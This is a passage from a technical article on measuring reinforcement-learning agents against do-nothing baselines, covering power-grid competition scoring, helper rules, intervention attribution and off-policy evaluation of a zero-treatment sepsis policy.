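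Normalising each scenario separately can be even more misleading. In the tank's 16 calm scenarios, doing nothing is perfect, so the denominator is zero and the score is undefined. In the four storms, the agent matches the best achievable policy and scores 100%. An evaluator who dropped the undefined scenarios and averaged the rest would report 100% for an agent that is worse overall than doing nothing.

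Averaging the returns first and dividing once is safer. The evaluator should also report the raw difference and the size of the gap. The evaluator can obtain an interval by repeatedly drawing whole scenarios at random from the test set, with replacement, and recalculating the score each time. If the gap is close to zero in some of these samples, the raw difference is the better result to publish.

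### How a simulated power grid fails

Power-grid control has one of the best-documented scoring scales based on a do-nothing policy. Knowing how a simulated grid fails makes the scores easier to interpret.

van der Sar and colleagues define *line loading* as the power flowing through a line divided by its thermal limit. A line at 0.9 is carrying 90% of what it can safely carry, and a line above 1 is overloaded. When the simulated protection devices disconnect a line that has stayed overloaded for too long, its electricity takes other routes and may overload those.

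For example, suppose three identical lines, each able to carry 40 megawatts, supply a town that needs 90. With all three in service, each carries 30 megawatts and its loading is 0.75. If lightning disconnects one, the other two must carry 45 megawatts each, and their loading rises to about 1.13. Unless someone reroutes or reduces the flow within a few steps, both disconnect and the town loses power. Engineers call such a chain of disconnections a *cascading failure*.

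The rules on the competition page, CodaLab's *L2RPN NEURIPS 2020* (2020), ended a scenario if any consumers lost power, more than one power plant was disconnected, or the grid split into separate parts. A line above 200% of its limit disconnected immediately. For smaller overloads, the page's text allows two five-minute steps, but its list of settings gives three. Such details affect the baseline because a longer allowance gives an overload more time to pass by itself, which may let the do-nothing policy survive longer.

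*Survival time* is the number of steps before the scenario ends in failure, up to a fixed maximum. It is easy to understand and compare, but it does not include the cost of the agent's actions, so the competition scored agents in monetary terms.

### The competition's scale

The organisers calculated the cost of each scenario from three items:

- *Energy losses*: the electricity that the lines turn into heat, at the market price.
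- *Redispatch*: changes to the output of power plants, at twice the market price, because the operator pays one producer to generate more and another to generate less.
- *Blackout*: all the electricity that consumers would have used from the failure to the end of the scenario, at more than the market price.

The do-nothing policy never pays for redispatch, so its cost consists of losses and, if the grid fails, the blackout. Blackouts dominate, and the do-nothing policy's costs could reach billions of dollars. The organisers found such figures hard to read and converted each scenario's cost to a score, with straight lines between four fixed points:

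| Score | What it represents |
|---|---|
| −100 | Blackout from the first step |
| 0 | The do-nothing policy's cost in that scenario |
| 80 | Completing the scenario without special savings |
| 100 | Completing it at a further 20% lower cost |

The 80-point level comes from an idealised run in which overloaded lines never disconnect and the only actions are to reconnect lines. Each agent's final score was its average over 24 week-long scenarios of 2,016 steps each. *Reinforcement learning for Energies of the future and carbon neutrality* (Serré, Boguslawski and colleagues, 2022) describes the 2022 competition, which kept the same range and again gave the do-nothing policy 0.

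This is a normalised score with a separate scale for harm. A rough calculation shows how differently it treats gains and losses. Assume that demand is constant and that operating costs are negligible beside blackout costs. If the do-nothing policy survives t₀ of T steps and the agent survives t, then:

Score ≈ 80 × (t − t₀) / (T − t₀) if the agent lasts at least as long

Score ≈ −100 × (t₀ − t) / t₀ if it fails sooner

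If the do-nothing policy lasts 200 of the 2,016 steps, an agent that lasts 100 steps longer earns about 4 points, and one that fails 100 steps sooner loses 50. If the do-nothing policy lasts only 10 steps, an agent that fails two steps sooner loses 20. Marot and colleagues acknowledge that the scale was sometimes too harsh around 0 and that agents lost up to 20 points over a few steps.

### Scenarios that doing nothing completes

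In an easy week, the do-nothing policy can complete the scenario, which would then be worth both 0 points as the baseline and 80 points for completion. The organisers therefore dropped the 80-point level for such weeks. An agent that also completes the week scores 0 if it matches the do-nothing policy's cost, above 0 if it reduces the cost, and slightly below 0 if its cost is slightly higher. An agent that causes a blackout can score as low as −100.

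The rule surprised some competitors. In *0 Score Issue*, a forum thread for a smaller practice competition, djmax008 (2020) asked why an agent had scored −0.0 on a scenario it had completed without a blackout. An organiser replied that this was not a bug, because doing nothing also completed the scenario and the agent had not reduced the losses.

A score of 0 correctly measures the value of the agent's intervention, because the agent prevented no blackout and saved no money. But under this rule, the average score does not measure reliability. If the do-nothing policy completed 6 of the 24 scenarios, an agent that kept the grid running in all 24 without special savings would average 18 × 80 / 24 = 60. If the do-nothing policy failed in every scenario, the same performance would average 80. Readers therefore need to know how many scenarios the do-nothing policy completed to interpret an agent's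 score.

Grid2Op's published scoring code has another weakness in these scenarios. It checks whether the do-nothing policy's cost exactly equals that of the idealised run, not whether the policy reached the end. The two costs can differ even when doing nothing succeeds, for example if a line stays out of service after maintenance because nobody reconnects it. The code then restores the 80-point level and spreads 80 points over what may be a very small saving. An agent that only reconnected the line could earn most of those points.

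The same code also has a problem at the top of the scale. To calculate energy losses, the program should subtract consumption from production, but the published version uses consumption for both. The losses therefore come out as zero, and a score of 100 requires running the grid at no cost. A 20% saving would earn about 4 of the last 20 points. It is unclear whether the 2020 competition ran this version. Nobody won the last 20 points that year, and Marot and colleagues wondered whether the task was too complex or the incentive too weak.

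### The 2020 results

On the robustness track, where agents faced an opponent, around 15 participants beat the organisers' expert system, which scored about 25. A team from the Chinese technology company Baidu won both tracks, scoring 59.26 on robustness and 51.06 on adaptability, which tested agents on mixes of renewable and conventional power they had not seen in training. These scores are now of historical interest, but they illustrate what readers can and can't learn from the scale.

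All of these scores are well above 0, so the leading agents' interventions helped on average. Some of that improvement required very little skill. In a separate comparison under the same kind of attacks, a policy that only reconnects lines scored 10.76 and Baidu's agent scored 61.05. On adaptability, the runner-up scored 49.32 with an expert system that simulated about 200 possible changes to the grid and chose among them. It finished less than two points behind the winner and just ahead of a learning agent that scored 49.26.

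Marot and colleagues give no confidence intervals for these scores. With 24 scenarios, a gap of two points could easily be due to chance. If the difference between two agents had a standard deviation of 20 points across scenarios, the 95% confidence interval around the average difference would be about ±8 points. Baidu's lead of more than 12 points on robustness is more convincing.

The agents also left nine of the robustness scenarios and seven of the adaptability scenarios unfinished. The organisers later judged three of those seven infeasible, because the grid was already badly overloaded when the agent took control. No agent could have earned the full 80 points in those three, so the highest achievable average was below the scale's maximum.

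### Survival in the 14-bus study

The June 2026 study *Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control* allows a more detailed comparison because it reports survival times as well as completions. It uses the small grid with 14 substations, or buses. Dmitruka and Freivalds trained a PPO agent and then distilled it by training simpler models to imitate its choices. They kept 200 of the 1,004 available episodes out of training and tested every policy on 100 of them, capping each episode at 6,048 steps, or three weeks.

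| | Do-nothing | PPO | Decision tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean survival (steps) | 1,584 | 3,884 | 4,728 |
| Median survival (steps) | 1,087 | 4,549 | 6,048 |
| Episodes reaching one week | 26 | 72 | 85 |
| Episodes reaching two weeks | 8 | 53 | 72 |
| Episodes reaching three weeks | 3 | 37 | 59 |
| Mean reward | 1,821 | 4,530 | 5,584 |

A random forest, which combines the output of 100 trees, also survived about 4,728 steps on average.

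With full survival as the reference, the normalised scores for mean survival are:

PPO: (3,884 − 1,584) / (6,048 − 1,584) = 51.5%

Decision tree: (4,728 − 1,584) / (6,048 − 1,584) = 70.4%

PPO therefore achieved about half of the possible improvement over doing nothing, and the tree about 70%. These figures measure only survival. In one episode, the tree completed all three weeks but briefly pushed a line above 120% of its limit. The simulator allows this for a short time, but a grid operator might not.

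#### The effect of the three-week cap

The cap cut short 59 of the tree's episodes but only 3 of the do-nothing policy's, so the tree's true advantage in survival time is probably larger than the table shows.

A longer cap would not necessarily raise the normalised scores, because it would also raise the reference. The completion counts show how much the time limit matters. If full completion is the reference, PPO's normalised score is 62% for reaching one week, 49% for two and 35% for three, while the tree's is 80%, 70% and 58%. Because the same agents can score so differently on the same episodes, any claim about their performance should include the time limit.

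#### The missing intervals and differences

The study gives no intervals, but its standard deviations for the reward allow a rough estimate. If the runs were independent, the tree's advantage over doing nothing would be about 3,760 ± 545, and its advantage over PPO about 1,050 ± 660. The true intervals are probably narrower because the policies faced the same episodes. Even in the worst case, where one policy does best exactly when the other does worst, the interval for the tree's advantage over PPO would widen only to about ±930. The ranking by average reward therefore does not depend on the correlation between the policies' rewards, which the study does not report.

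These intervals account for the choice of episodes but not for variation between training runs. The study describes one trained PPO agent, and another run might have produced a better or worse one. Van der Sar and colleagues trained each of their PPO agents five times and averaged the results.

Without the difference in each episode, a reader also can't tell how often the agents did harm. The do-nothing policy reached one week in 26 episodes, and the tree failed to do so in 15. Anywhere from 0 to 15 of the tree's failures could be in episodes where the do-nothing policy succeeded. The exact number would be clear from a table that counts the episodes in which both policies succeeded, both failed, only the tree succeeded, or only the do-nothing policy succeeded.

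#### The episode in which every agent fails

Plots of three individual episodes show differences that the average hides. In episode 9, the do-nothing policy failed at around step 500, PPO at about 3,700 and the tree at about 4,800, so intervention kept the grid running for many days longer. In episode 2, all four policies failed at about the same time, so the intervention value for that episode is close to zero, although the grid clearly needed intervention.

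Dmitruka and Freivalds suggest that such cases may need more kinds of action or longer-term planning. If episode 2 is impossible to complete, full survival is too demanding a reference, and the normalised scores of 51.5% and 70.4% understate what the agents achieved. If it is possible, the scores are fair and the agents can still improve.

A stronger comparison policy could help distinguish these explanations. On the same 14-bus grid, van der Sar and colleagues tested a greedy policy, which does not learn. When a line approaches its limit, the policy simulates every permitted change one step ahead and picks the best. It completed all the validation episodes. Doing nothing completed none and survived 20.9% of the steps, while PPO survived 87.3%, a normalised score of 84%. The episode lengths and training methods differ from those in the 2026 study, so the two PPO scores do not show which agent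 is better. But if the greedy policy could also complete episode 2, the failure there would be due to the four policies rather than the grid.

Greedy search survived only 9.0% of the steps when van der Sar and colleagues added an opponent that attacked lines. A PPO agent trained against such attacks survived 5.7%, and the do-nothing policy survived 1.9%. The PPO agent lasted three times as long as the do-nothing policy, but its normalised score was only 4%.

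## Finding which interventions earn the gain

A positive intervention value shows that the whole tested system did better than doing nothing. That system usually includes more than the learned policy. In power-grid control, for example, engineers add hand-written rules that determine when the policy may act, repair the grid after a disturbance, and undo the policy's changes afterwards. Some or most of the gain may come from these rules.

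### Hand-written rules around the learned policy

van der Sar and colleagues reviewed 26 grid controllers and describe three common rules.

The *activation threshold* is a danger level below which the controller bypasses the agent and takes the null action. In grid control, the danger level is the loading of the most heavily loaded line. Thresholds range from 0.6 to 1.0, with a mean of about 0.93 for finished agents, and tend to be higher on larger grids. Baidu's winning entry in the 2020 competition applied its threshold to a forecast, simulating the null action one step ahead and running the agent only if a line would then be overloaded.

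*Automatic line reconnection* returns a line to service as soon as the simulator allows, which is ten steps after an overload disconnects it. Maintenance and simulated attacks also disconnect lines. A grid is usually more robust with most of its lines connected, so designers rarely leave reconnection to the agent.

*Return to the original layout* reverses the agent's changes once the danger has passed, meaning that every line is below a second threshold, which averages 0.89. The rule is based on the assumption that the original layout is the most stable. One controller restores the layout only between 3 and 6 in the morning, when the grid tends to be calmer. Another enforces a minimum interval between reversals so that the grid doesn't switch back and forth.

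According to the survey, all 26 solutions it reviewed use expert rules, although its overview lists no rules for two of them. In some controllers, the learned part has a minor role. In one from 2024, a hand-written expert system makes every change to the grid's layout and decides when to use the learned part, which adjusts batteries and renewable output.

Rules can also make it harder to tell how much reward comes from the agent's actions. *MARL2GRID-TR* (Marchesini, Boguslawski and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark in which several agents share a grid. After the agents act, the rules can take control for many steps while reward keeps accruing. In tasks where the agents adjust generation, the rules also reconnect lines during those steps, so reward that came from a reconnection can appear to come from the agents' last action.

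### Adding and removing rules

An evaluator can test a rule by adding it to the do-nothing policy or removing it from the full agent. Adding the rule works well for line reconnection. In the comparison under attack described earlier, a policy that only reconnected lines scored 10.76, about 18% of the 61.05 that Baidu's agent scored.

The other two rules have no effect when the evaluator adds them to the do-nothing policy. An activation threshold controls when an agent acts, but this policy never acts. It also never changes the layout, so the reversal rule has no changes to undo. The evaluator has to measure these rules by removing them from an agent that acts.

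Marchesini and colleagues made this comparison in RL2Grid. Their "idle" rule is the 95% activation threshold described earlier, and their "recovery" rule also returns the grid to its original layout, one substation per step. The table gives survival as a share of a simulated month.

| Grid and learning algorithm | No rule | Idle rule | Recovery rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 substations, PPO | 0.74 | 0.99 | 0.97 |
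| 14 substations, DQN | 0.07 | 0.86 | 0.74 |
| 14 substations, SAC | 0.17 | 0.56 | 0.16 |
| 36 substations with attacks, PPO | 0.06 | 0.17 | 0.29 |
| 118 substations with attacks, PPO | 0.04 | 0.18 | 0.28 |

On the smallest grid, restoring the layout made every algorithm do worse than the idle rule alone, and it cancelled the benefit for SAC. On the larger grids, it helped in all nine combinations of grid and algorithm. A rule's effect on a small test grid is therefore a poor guide to its effect elsewhere.

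As noted earlier, these figures do not separate the rules' effects on training from their effects on testing. They may also understate the rules' benefit, because all agents had the same 48-hour limit and those with rules completed fewer training steps.

van der Sar and colleagues separated the two effects in their own experiments. They trained PPO agents with thresholds of 0.8, 0.9, 0.95 and 0.99, and tested some of them with a different threshold from the one used in training. The best agents used 0.99 throughout, even when an opponent attacked lines and earlier intervention might have seemed wiser. An agent trained at 0.95 was competitive with them when its threshold was raised to 0.99 for the test. This suggests that much of the benefit comes from leaving the grid alone during the test. The survey expects performance to fall again above 1.0, where the agent would act too late.

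### A ladder of baselines

Even after an evaluator accounts for the rules, a learned policy might choose actions no better than those a simple method would choose at the same moments. The evaluator can check this by running increasingly capable baselines on the same scenarios.

| Policy | What a gain over the row above shows |
|---|---|
| Do-nothing | (starting point) |
| Do-nothing with line reconnection | Automatic repair helps |
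| One constant action above the threshold | A single good change helps |
| Greedy one-step search above the threshold | Choosing among actions helps |
| Tuned conventional controller | Planning or optimisation helps |
| Full agent | Learning helps |

From the constant action onwards, each policy should have the same threshold, helper rules and permitted actions as the agent. Otherwise a difference in score between two rows could come from those settings. A policy can score lower than the one above it, which shows that the extra complexity did not help.

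The survey's experiments cover part of this ladder for the 14-substation grid. In the test without attacks, doing nothing survived 20.9% of the steps, and the greedy and PPO policies used the same threshold of 0.95 and the same reconnection rule. van der Sar and colleagues also varied the number of actions the policies could use.

| Permitted actions | Greedy | PPO |
|---|---|---|
| 133 | 100% | 87.3% |
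| 73 | 99.7% | 77.9% |
| 9 | 52.1% | 56.2% |

With only nine actions, the greedy policy achieved about two-fifths of the possible improvement over doing nothing. Some of that improvement may come from reconnection, which the do-nothing policy lacked. PPO beat greedy search by four percentage points with nine actions but lost by almost 13 points with 133 actions, so evaluators who each tested only one list could reach opposite conclusions about learning. The PPO figures may be too low for some lists, because the experiments kept the training settings fixed and, in a supplementary test, other settings changed the results substantially.

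Learning could improve decision speed as well as survival. On the small grid, greedy search took about 370 milliseconds per decision with 133 actions, while PPO took about 2. The 36-substation grid has 66,810 possible substation changes. Even if each simulation took no longer than on the small grid, checking them all would take about three minutes of a five-minute step. An agent that only matches greedy search on survival could therefore still be useful on a large grid.

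Competitors often avoid this problem by shortening the list of actions. In the 2022 power-network competition, the runner-up searched 314 layout changes and used a conventional optimiser to adjust generation. The team also tried reinforcement learning but could not improve on this method. The third-placed entry, which also used no learning, chose among 1,000 randomly selected line-switching actions, combined with changes in generation. The winner combined learning with a tree search that looks several steps ahead.

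### When one action dominates

*Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control* shows why the easily overlooked constant-action baseline matters. Its PPO agent had 219 possible actions. In a dataset of states where at least one line was above 85% of its capacity, the agent used 149 of those actions but chose two far more often than the rest. It chose action 147, which rearranges substation 8, about 2,700 times and action 67, which rearranges substation 3, about 1,540 times.

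The decision tree distilled from this agent concentrates its choices even more. In the published diagram, one leaf covers 89.6% of the samples and always selects action 147, while most of the smaller leaves select action 67. The diagram shows only the top of an 18-level tree, so the large leaf may split further down and assign other actions to some of its states.

The tree survives about three times as long as the do-nothing policy, but a single change to the grid might account for much of the gain. Grid2Op has "set" actions, which put a substation into a specified layout and have no effect if it is already in that layout. If action 147 is a set action, the tree could select it hundreds of times while changing the grid only once.

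The next baseline to test is a policy that takes action 147 whenever a line passes the threshold and otherwise does nothing. If it survives almost as long as the tree, the agent's main achievement was finding a better layout, which operators could adopt permanently without running an agent. If it fails much sooner, the tree's other choices matter. Allowing the baseline to use action 67 as well would show how much this second common action adds. The study's only non-learning baseline is the do-nothing policy, so the results do not distinguish these possibilities.

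Other results on 14-substation grids are mixed on whether a few actions are enough. A 2021 agent described in the survey completed 96.5% of week-long scenarios using very few layouts. It changed only substations 1, 3 and 8, which include the two that actions 67 and 147 rearrange. But the greedy policy with nine permitted actions survived only about half the steps, so a short list is not enough if it contains the wrong actions.

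The evaluator should choose the constant action using training scenarios. The action the agent takes most often may not be the best candidate. In RL2Grid, Marchesini and colleagues used a more systematic method. They sampled individual layout changes in simulation and ranked them by how long each kept the grid running. An evaluator could test each of the top few actions in such a ranking as a constant policy.

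### Screening for a benefit from learning

Comparing a tuned conventional controller with the full agent takes the most resources of any part of the ladder, because it requires training. An evaluator can first run the screening test from *To Learn or Not to Learn*. The test applies to problems where engineers have a model of the system, or can build one from data, and could use model predictive control (MPC).

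The first part of the test asks how much better information would help. It simulates an ordinary MPC controller, which plans as if there were no disturbances, and an "oracle" that knows every disturbance in advance. The *knowledge advantage* is the average proportion of the cost that the oracle saves:

κ = average of (1 − oracle's cost / ordinary controller's cost)

If the ordinary controller has a cost of 100 and the oracle has a cost of 90, κ is 0.1. A value near zero means even perfect knowledge would barely improve control, so the evaluator can stop there.

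If κ is high, the second part checks whether the model's errors follow a pattern that an agent could learn. It measures how strongly the errors depend on the system's state and the control input, and compares this with the dependence expected by chance, which it estimates by pairing the errors from each recorded run with the states and inputs from another. The resulting *learnability* score runs from 0, for no more dependence than chance, to 1.

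| Problem | Knowledge advantage | Learnability | MPC cost | Best learning agent's cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pole, noise in velocity | 0.11 | not needed | 101.4 | 103.5 |
| Balancing a pole, noise in all measurements of state | 0.88 | 0.00 | 88.0 | 93.3 |
| Balancing a pole, unmodelled force from the track | 0.98 | 0.98 | 104.2 | 96.3 |
| Chemical reactor | 0.003 | not needed | 1,332.1 | 1,345.5 |
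| Small drone near the ground | 0.04 | not needed | 4.07 | 4.59 |

The test was right in all five cases. In the second case, random noise disturbed all four cart-and-pole variables, so the oracle did far better than ordinary MPC, but the noise had no pattern for an agent to learn. Only the track force problem passed both parts of the test, and the SAC agent beat MPC on it in all five training runs. PPO failed to converge on the same problem, which illustrates the paper's point that a pass means only that learning may help. Ruling out the other four problems with the test was 7 to 21 times faster than tuning and training the agents on them.

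The evidence is limited to five cases with one pass, and the method does not yet scale to large systems. In a separate trial, the step that estimates the model's uncertainty exceeded a two-hour limit at ten measured outputs. The 14-substation grid has twice that many in line loadings alone. The test also compares only control costs, so it would miss an agent whose advantage is speed.

### The effect of a single intervention

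The ladder shows which part of a controller earns the gain, but not which of its interventions do. To find those, an evaluator can cancel one intervention at a time:

1. Run the agent and save the simulator's state just before each intervention.
2. Restart from one of these states and take the null action for that step.
3. Let the agent choose every later action itself, facing the same disturbances as before.
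4. Subtract the new return from the original one.

If the future is random, the evaluator repeats both runs over many possible futures and averages the results. The average estimates:

Effect of action a in state s = Q(s, a) − Q(s, null)

Here Q(s, a) is the expected return from taking action a in state s and then following the agent's policy. Researchers who study side effects use a related comparison called stepwise inaction. DQN agents learn estimates of Q, but simulation is a better check because those estimates may be wrong in the same states where the agent makes mistakes.

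After the evaluator cancels an action, the agent has to choose its later actions again because the original ones may no longer make sense. For example, Grid2Op has "change" actions that move equipment to the connection it is not using. If the evaluator cancelled one of these but replayed a later one meant to reverse it, the replay would disturb a layout that was already correct.

#### A worked example

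In an invented example, a grid runs for up to 1,000 steps and the return is the number of steps it survives. The agent intervenes three times:

- At step 100, it rearranges a substation for no good reason. The new layout will cause a blackout at step 300.
- At step 299, the last moment at which it can prevent the blackout, it restores the layout.
- At step 649, it reroutes power around a storm-damaged line, just in time to prevent a blackout at step 650.

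The agent survives all 1,000 steps. The do-nothing policy never causes the first problem, but the storm ends its run at step 650. The agent's intervention value is therefore +350 steps.

| Cancelled intervention | Steps survived | Effect of the intervention |
|---|---|---|
| Rearranging the substation | 1,000 | 0 |
| Restoring the layout | 300 | +700 |
| Rerouting power | 650 | +350 |

The three effects add up to 1,050, three times the actual gain. Restoring the layout only repaired damage the agent had caused, even though it looks like the agent's best decision. The original mistake has an effect of 0 because the agent repairs it in time. If the evaluator cancels the mistake, the agent has no reason to restore anything, so the two interventions together contribute nothing.

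The effects do not sum to the intervention value because each comparison assumes that the agent makes all its other decisions as usual. To get effects that do, the evaluator can switch the agent off permanently after each intervention in turn. The grid survives 650 steps with no interventions, 300 if the agent stops after the first, 650 if it stops after the second, and 1,000 if it stops after the third. The successive differences are −350, +350 and +350, which sum to the intervention value of +350. The first intervention was therefore a mistake, the second repaired it, and the third was useful.

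Switching the agent off can also mislead when a manoeuvre needs two actions and the first may do harm unless the second follows. The first action would then be assigned a large negative effect and the second a large positive one, even though the agent had planned both. An evaluator who sees such a pair should also cancel both actions together.

Timing also affects the results. If the agent had restored the layout at step 200, cancelling that action would have made almost no difference, because the agent could have restored it at step 201. Cancelling a single step measures the value of acting then instead of one step later. To measure the value of the intervention itself, the evaluator can block the action for longer, for example until the danger has passed.

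### Counting the cost of intervening

Return alone can make an unnecessary intervention look harmless. In the example, rearranging the substation had no effect on survival, but it led to two switching operations that the grid did not need. If each intervention costs c, the value of an agent that makes n interventions on average is:

Net intervention value = Δ(π, 0) − c × n

With this cost included, the effect of the first intervention falls from 0 to −2c. (If the return already includes switching costs, the evaluator should not subtract them again.)

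When the penalty for an intervention is unknown, the evaluator can calculate a break-even value. Suppose one agent survives 300 steps longer than another but makes 60 more interventions. It is the better choice only if the penalty for each intervention is less than five steps of survival.

The right penalty for each layout change in a power grid is uncertain. Marchesini and colleagues describe these changes as virtually free economically because operators make them by remote switch, but they also note a debate about how often operators can safely switch each component without degrading it. Grid2Op limits switching frequency with cooldown periods, but an agent can obey these and still switch more often than an operator would accept.

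A useful count of interventions covers the steps at which the grid layout actually changed. The survey's results list how many different actions each agent used, which does not show how often it switched. Counting every command would overstate the frequency, since some commands leave the grid unchanged. van der Sar and colleagues found that higher activation thresholds reduced these redundant commands. The count should also list changes made by helper rules separately, because returning to the original layout adds switching operations.

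A low count can also result from how the agent was trained. The winner of the 2023 power-network competition received a bonus of 4 points whenever it took the null action, while the part of its reward based on line loading could not exceed 2.

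## Estimating a no-treatment policy from past records

An evaluator can run the do-nothing policy in a simulator as often as needed, but cannot run it on patients in intensive care. *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (2023) lists the main treatments for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, as antibiotics or antivirals, intravenous fluids, and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure). No hospital would withhold fluids and vasopressors from patients in shock to get a baseline for a learning agent.

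Researchers estimate the value of a no-treatment policy from the records of patients whom doctors have already treated. This is *off-policy evaluation*, which means estimating one policy's value from data recorded while another policy, here the doctors' own, was being followed. Paired comparison is impossible because each patient received only one course of treatment.

Much of this research uses MIMIC-III, a public database of intensive care stays at a Boston hospital. Researchers usually divide each stay into four-hour steps and sort the doses of fluids and vasopressors into five levels each, which gives 25 possible actions. The "zero-drug" policy always takes the null action, a zero dose of both, although its patients would still receive antibiotics and other care.

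### Weighting the records

The most common method gives each recorded patient an *importance weight*. Patients count for more if the policy under test would have been more likely than the doctors to give the treatment they received. For patient i, with actions a and states s at steps 1 to T:

wᵢ = [π(a₁|s₁) / b(a₁|s₁)] × … × [π(a_T|s_T) / b(a_T|s_T)]

V̂(π) = Σ wᵢGᵢ / Σ wᵢ

Here π(a|s) is the probability that the tested policy takes action a in state s, b(a|s) is the probability that the doctors take it, and Gᵢ is the patient's return. Researchers have to estimate b from the same records.

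This version is called weighted importance sampling. Dividing by the sum of the weights introduces some bias, but dividing by the number of patients can produce far larger errors. Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, tried both on sepsis records, where the true value had to lie between −100 and 100. Dividing by the number of patients gave estimates that fell outside that range by many orders of magnitude.

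For the do-nothing policy, π is 1 for the null action and 0 for every other action. A single dose at any step makes the product zero, so the estimate uses only patients whose records show no fluids or vasopressors.

### The zero-drug result

The best-known learned policy for sepsis is the AI Clinician. According to Imperial College London, the developers built 500 models of patients from MIMIC-III, chose the best policy by off-policy evaluation and tested it on records from a second database. The original paper, *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2018), reports that the value of the agent's treatments was "on average reliably higher" than the value of the doctors' treatments.

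One of its figures also shows estimates for a random policy and the zero-drug policy. Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019) pointed out in *Does the “Artificial Intelligence Clinician” learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* that the zero-drug policy beat the doctors in most of the 500 models. Taken literally, the figure means that septic patients would usually do better if doctors gave them no fluids or vasopressors.

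Gottesman and colleagues, who include three of the AI Clinician's developers, found the same effect in 19,275 MIMIC-III patients. They sorted the patients' measurements into 750 states, split the data at random 50 times into training and test sets, and estimated the values of four policies: the learned one, the doctors', a random one and never treating. Never treating seemed best under a form of weighted importance sampling.

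They also give a way to check whether such values are plausible. The reward was 100 for survival and −100 for death, with a discount factor of 0.95 per step and an average stay of 13 steps. The doctors' patients had a death rate of 21%, which corresponds to a value of about 0.95¹³ × (79 − 21) ≈ 30. A value of about 50 would mean that nobody died. Estimating the learned policy's value with a model of the patients gave about 70, which would require no deaths and much shorter stays.

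### Why never treating looks good

Untreated patients are mostly less ill than treated ones, and the records include almost no severely ill patients who went untreated.

A hospital has 800 mild patients, of whom 5% die with or without treatment, and 200 severe patients, of whom 40% die if treated and 80% if untreated. Doctors treat most of the severe patients:

| Group | Patients | Left untreated | Deaths among the untreated | Weight of each untreated patient |
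|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 800 | 400 | 20 | 800 / 400 = 2 |
| Severe | 200 | 5 | 4 | 200 / 5 = 40 |

If no one were treated, 40 mild and 160 severe patients would die, or 20% of all patients. A naive estimate uses only the 405 untreated patients, 24 of whom died, and gives a death rate of 5.9%. Since the hospital's observed death rate is 12.2%, this estimate makes treatment appear to be killing people.

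The naive estimate fails because of *confounding*: severity affects both who gets treated and who dies. If the records show each patient's severity, the weights in the last column correct for it:

(2 × 20 + 40 × 4) / (400 × 2 + 5 × 40) = 200 / 1,000 = 20%

The estimate is correct, but it depends heavily on the outcomes of the five untreated severe patients. Each of them represents 40 patients, so the estimate would have been 16% if three of the five had died instead of four, and 24% if all five had died.

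The *effective sample size* measures how much information remains after weighting. Sun and Tang (2025), in *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, use the standard formula:

ESS = (Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ²

In the example, the effective sample size is 1,000² / (400 × 2² + 5 × 40²), or about 104. The 405 untreated patients therefore give an estimate about as precise as 104 equally weighted patients would. Even 104 overstates the estimate's reliability, because all of its information about severe patients comes from five people.

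An estimate can have a larger effective sample size and still be less accurate. Evaluators often cap the largest weights to reduce noise, as Sun and Tang do. Capping the weights at 10 in this example would raise the effective sample size to 344 but lower the estimated death rate to 9.4%, less than half the true rate. The naive estimate gives all 405 patients equal weight, so it has the largest effective sample size and the largest error.

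If the doctors had treated all 200 severe patients, no weighting could have corrected the estimate. It would have been 5%, based on 400 equally weighted mild patients, and the calculation would not have revealed the problem. Off-policy evaluation therefore assumes *coverage*, which means that in every situation, the doctors sometimes took the action the tested policy would take.

#### Real patients and longer stays

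Real records are harder to correct than the example because severity is not a single label. Gottesman and colleagues compressed 47 measurements per patient into a limited number of states. When they repeated this step with 100 states and different random starting points, the resulting policies matched the first one on only 26% of treatment choices. Any information about severity lost in the compression becomes a source of confounding.

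The number of steps is another problem. Suppose doctors leave a certain kind of patient untreated half the time at each step. Over a 13-step stay, only one such patient in 8,192 would remain untreated throughout.

Learned policies can also match very few past records. In one test set of 3,855 patients, Gottesman and colleagues found on average only 25 whose entire treatment matched the learned policy. Those patients stayed for an average of 3.7 steps instead of 13. Even a policy that always chose the doctors' most common action matched only 167 patients, with an average stay of 6 steps.

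### Using the null policy to test the estimator

The zero-drug result is useless as medical advice, but it gives evaluators an easy way to test an estimator. Before trusting its estimate for a learned policy, they can use the same estimator to score an obviously harmful null policy. If the null policy scores well, a high score for the learned policy isn't good evidence either, because both scores depend on the same records and assumptions.

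In *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019) disagree with the last step. They accept that the zero-drug estimate uses only the healthiest patients, but deny that the AI Clinician's estimate has the same problem. They argue that if a bias towards healthy patients had dominated, their agent would have recommended no drugs, whereas it recommends more vasopressors than doctors give. They add that the doctors' policy is closer to the zero-drug policy than the agent's is, yet has the lowest value of the three.

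This is a good argument that the agent did not simply learn to withhold drugs, but it does not show that the agent's estimate is sound. Weighting selects patients whose treatment matches the tested policy, and they can be unusual for many reasons besides receiving no drugs. Komorowski and colleagues also report that in 513 of the 750 states, more than 5% of the recorded decisions matched the agent's recommendation. But the weights depend on matching at every step, and a match rate of 5% or even 50% per step leaves very few complete matches over a long stay.

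The null policy can also reveal flaws in simpler evaluation methods. Some researchers plot patients' death rates against the gap between the dose they received and the dose the agent recommended, and treat the lowest death rate at zero gap as evidence that the agent found the right dose. The AI Clinician paper makes a similar argument, reporting that mortality was lowest where doctors' doses matched the agent's. Gottesman and colleagues got the expected U-shaped curve for their own learned policy, but also for a random policy and for never treating. For vasopressors, the three curves were indistinguishable. Sicker patients receive higher doses and die more often, so patients close to a zero dose survive more often whether or not zero is the right dose.

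In *Unifying Cardiovascular Modelling with Deep Reinforcement Learning for Uncertainty Aware Control*, Nanayakkara, Clermont and colleagues (2021) decline to report off-policy estimates for their sepsis agent. They explain that a policy of never treating critical patients would get a misleadingly high estimate, because most patients who died had been treated and would therefore drop out of the calculation.

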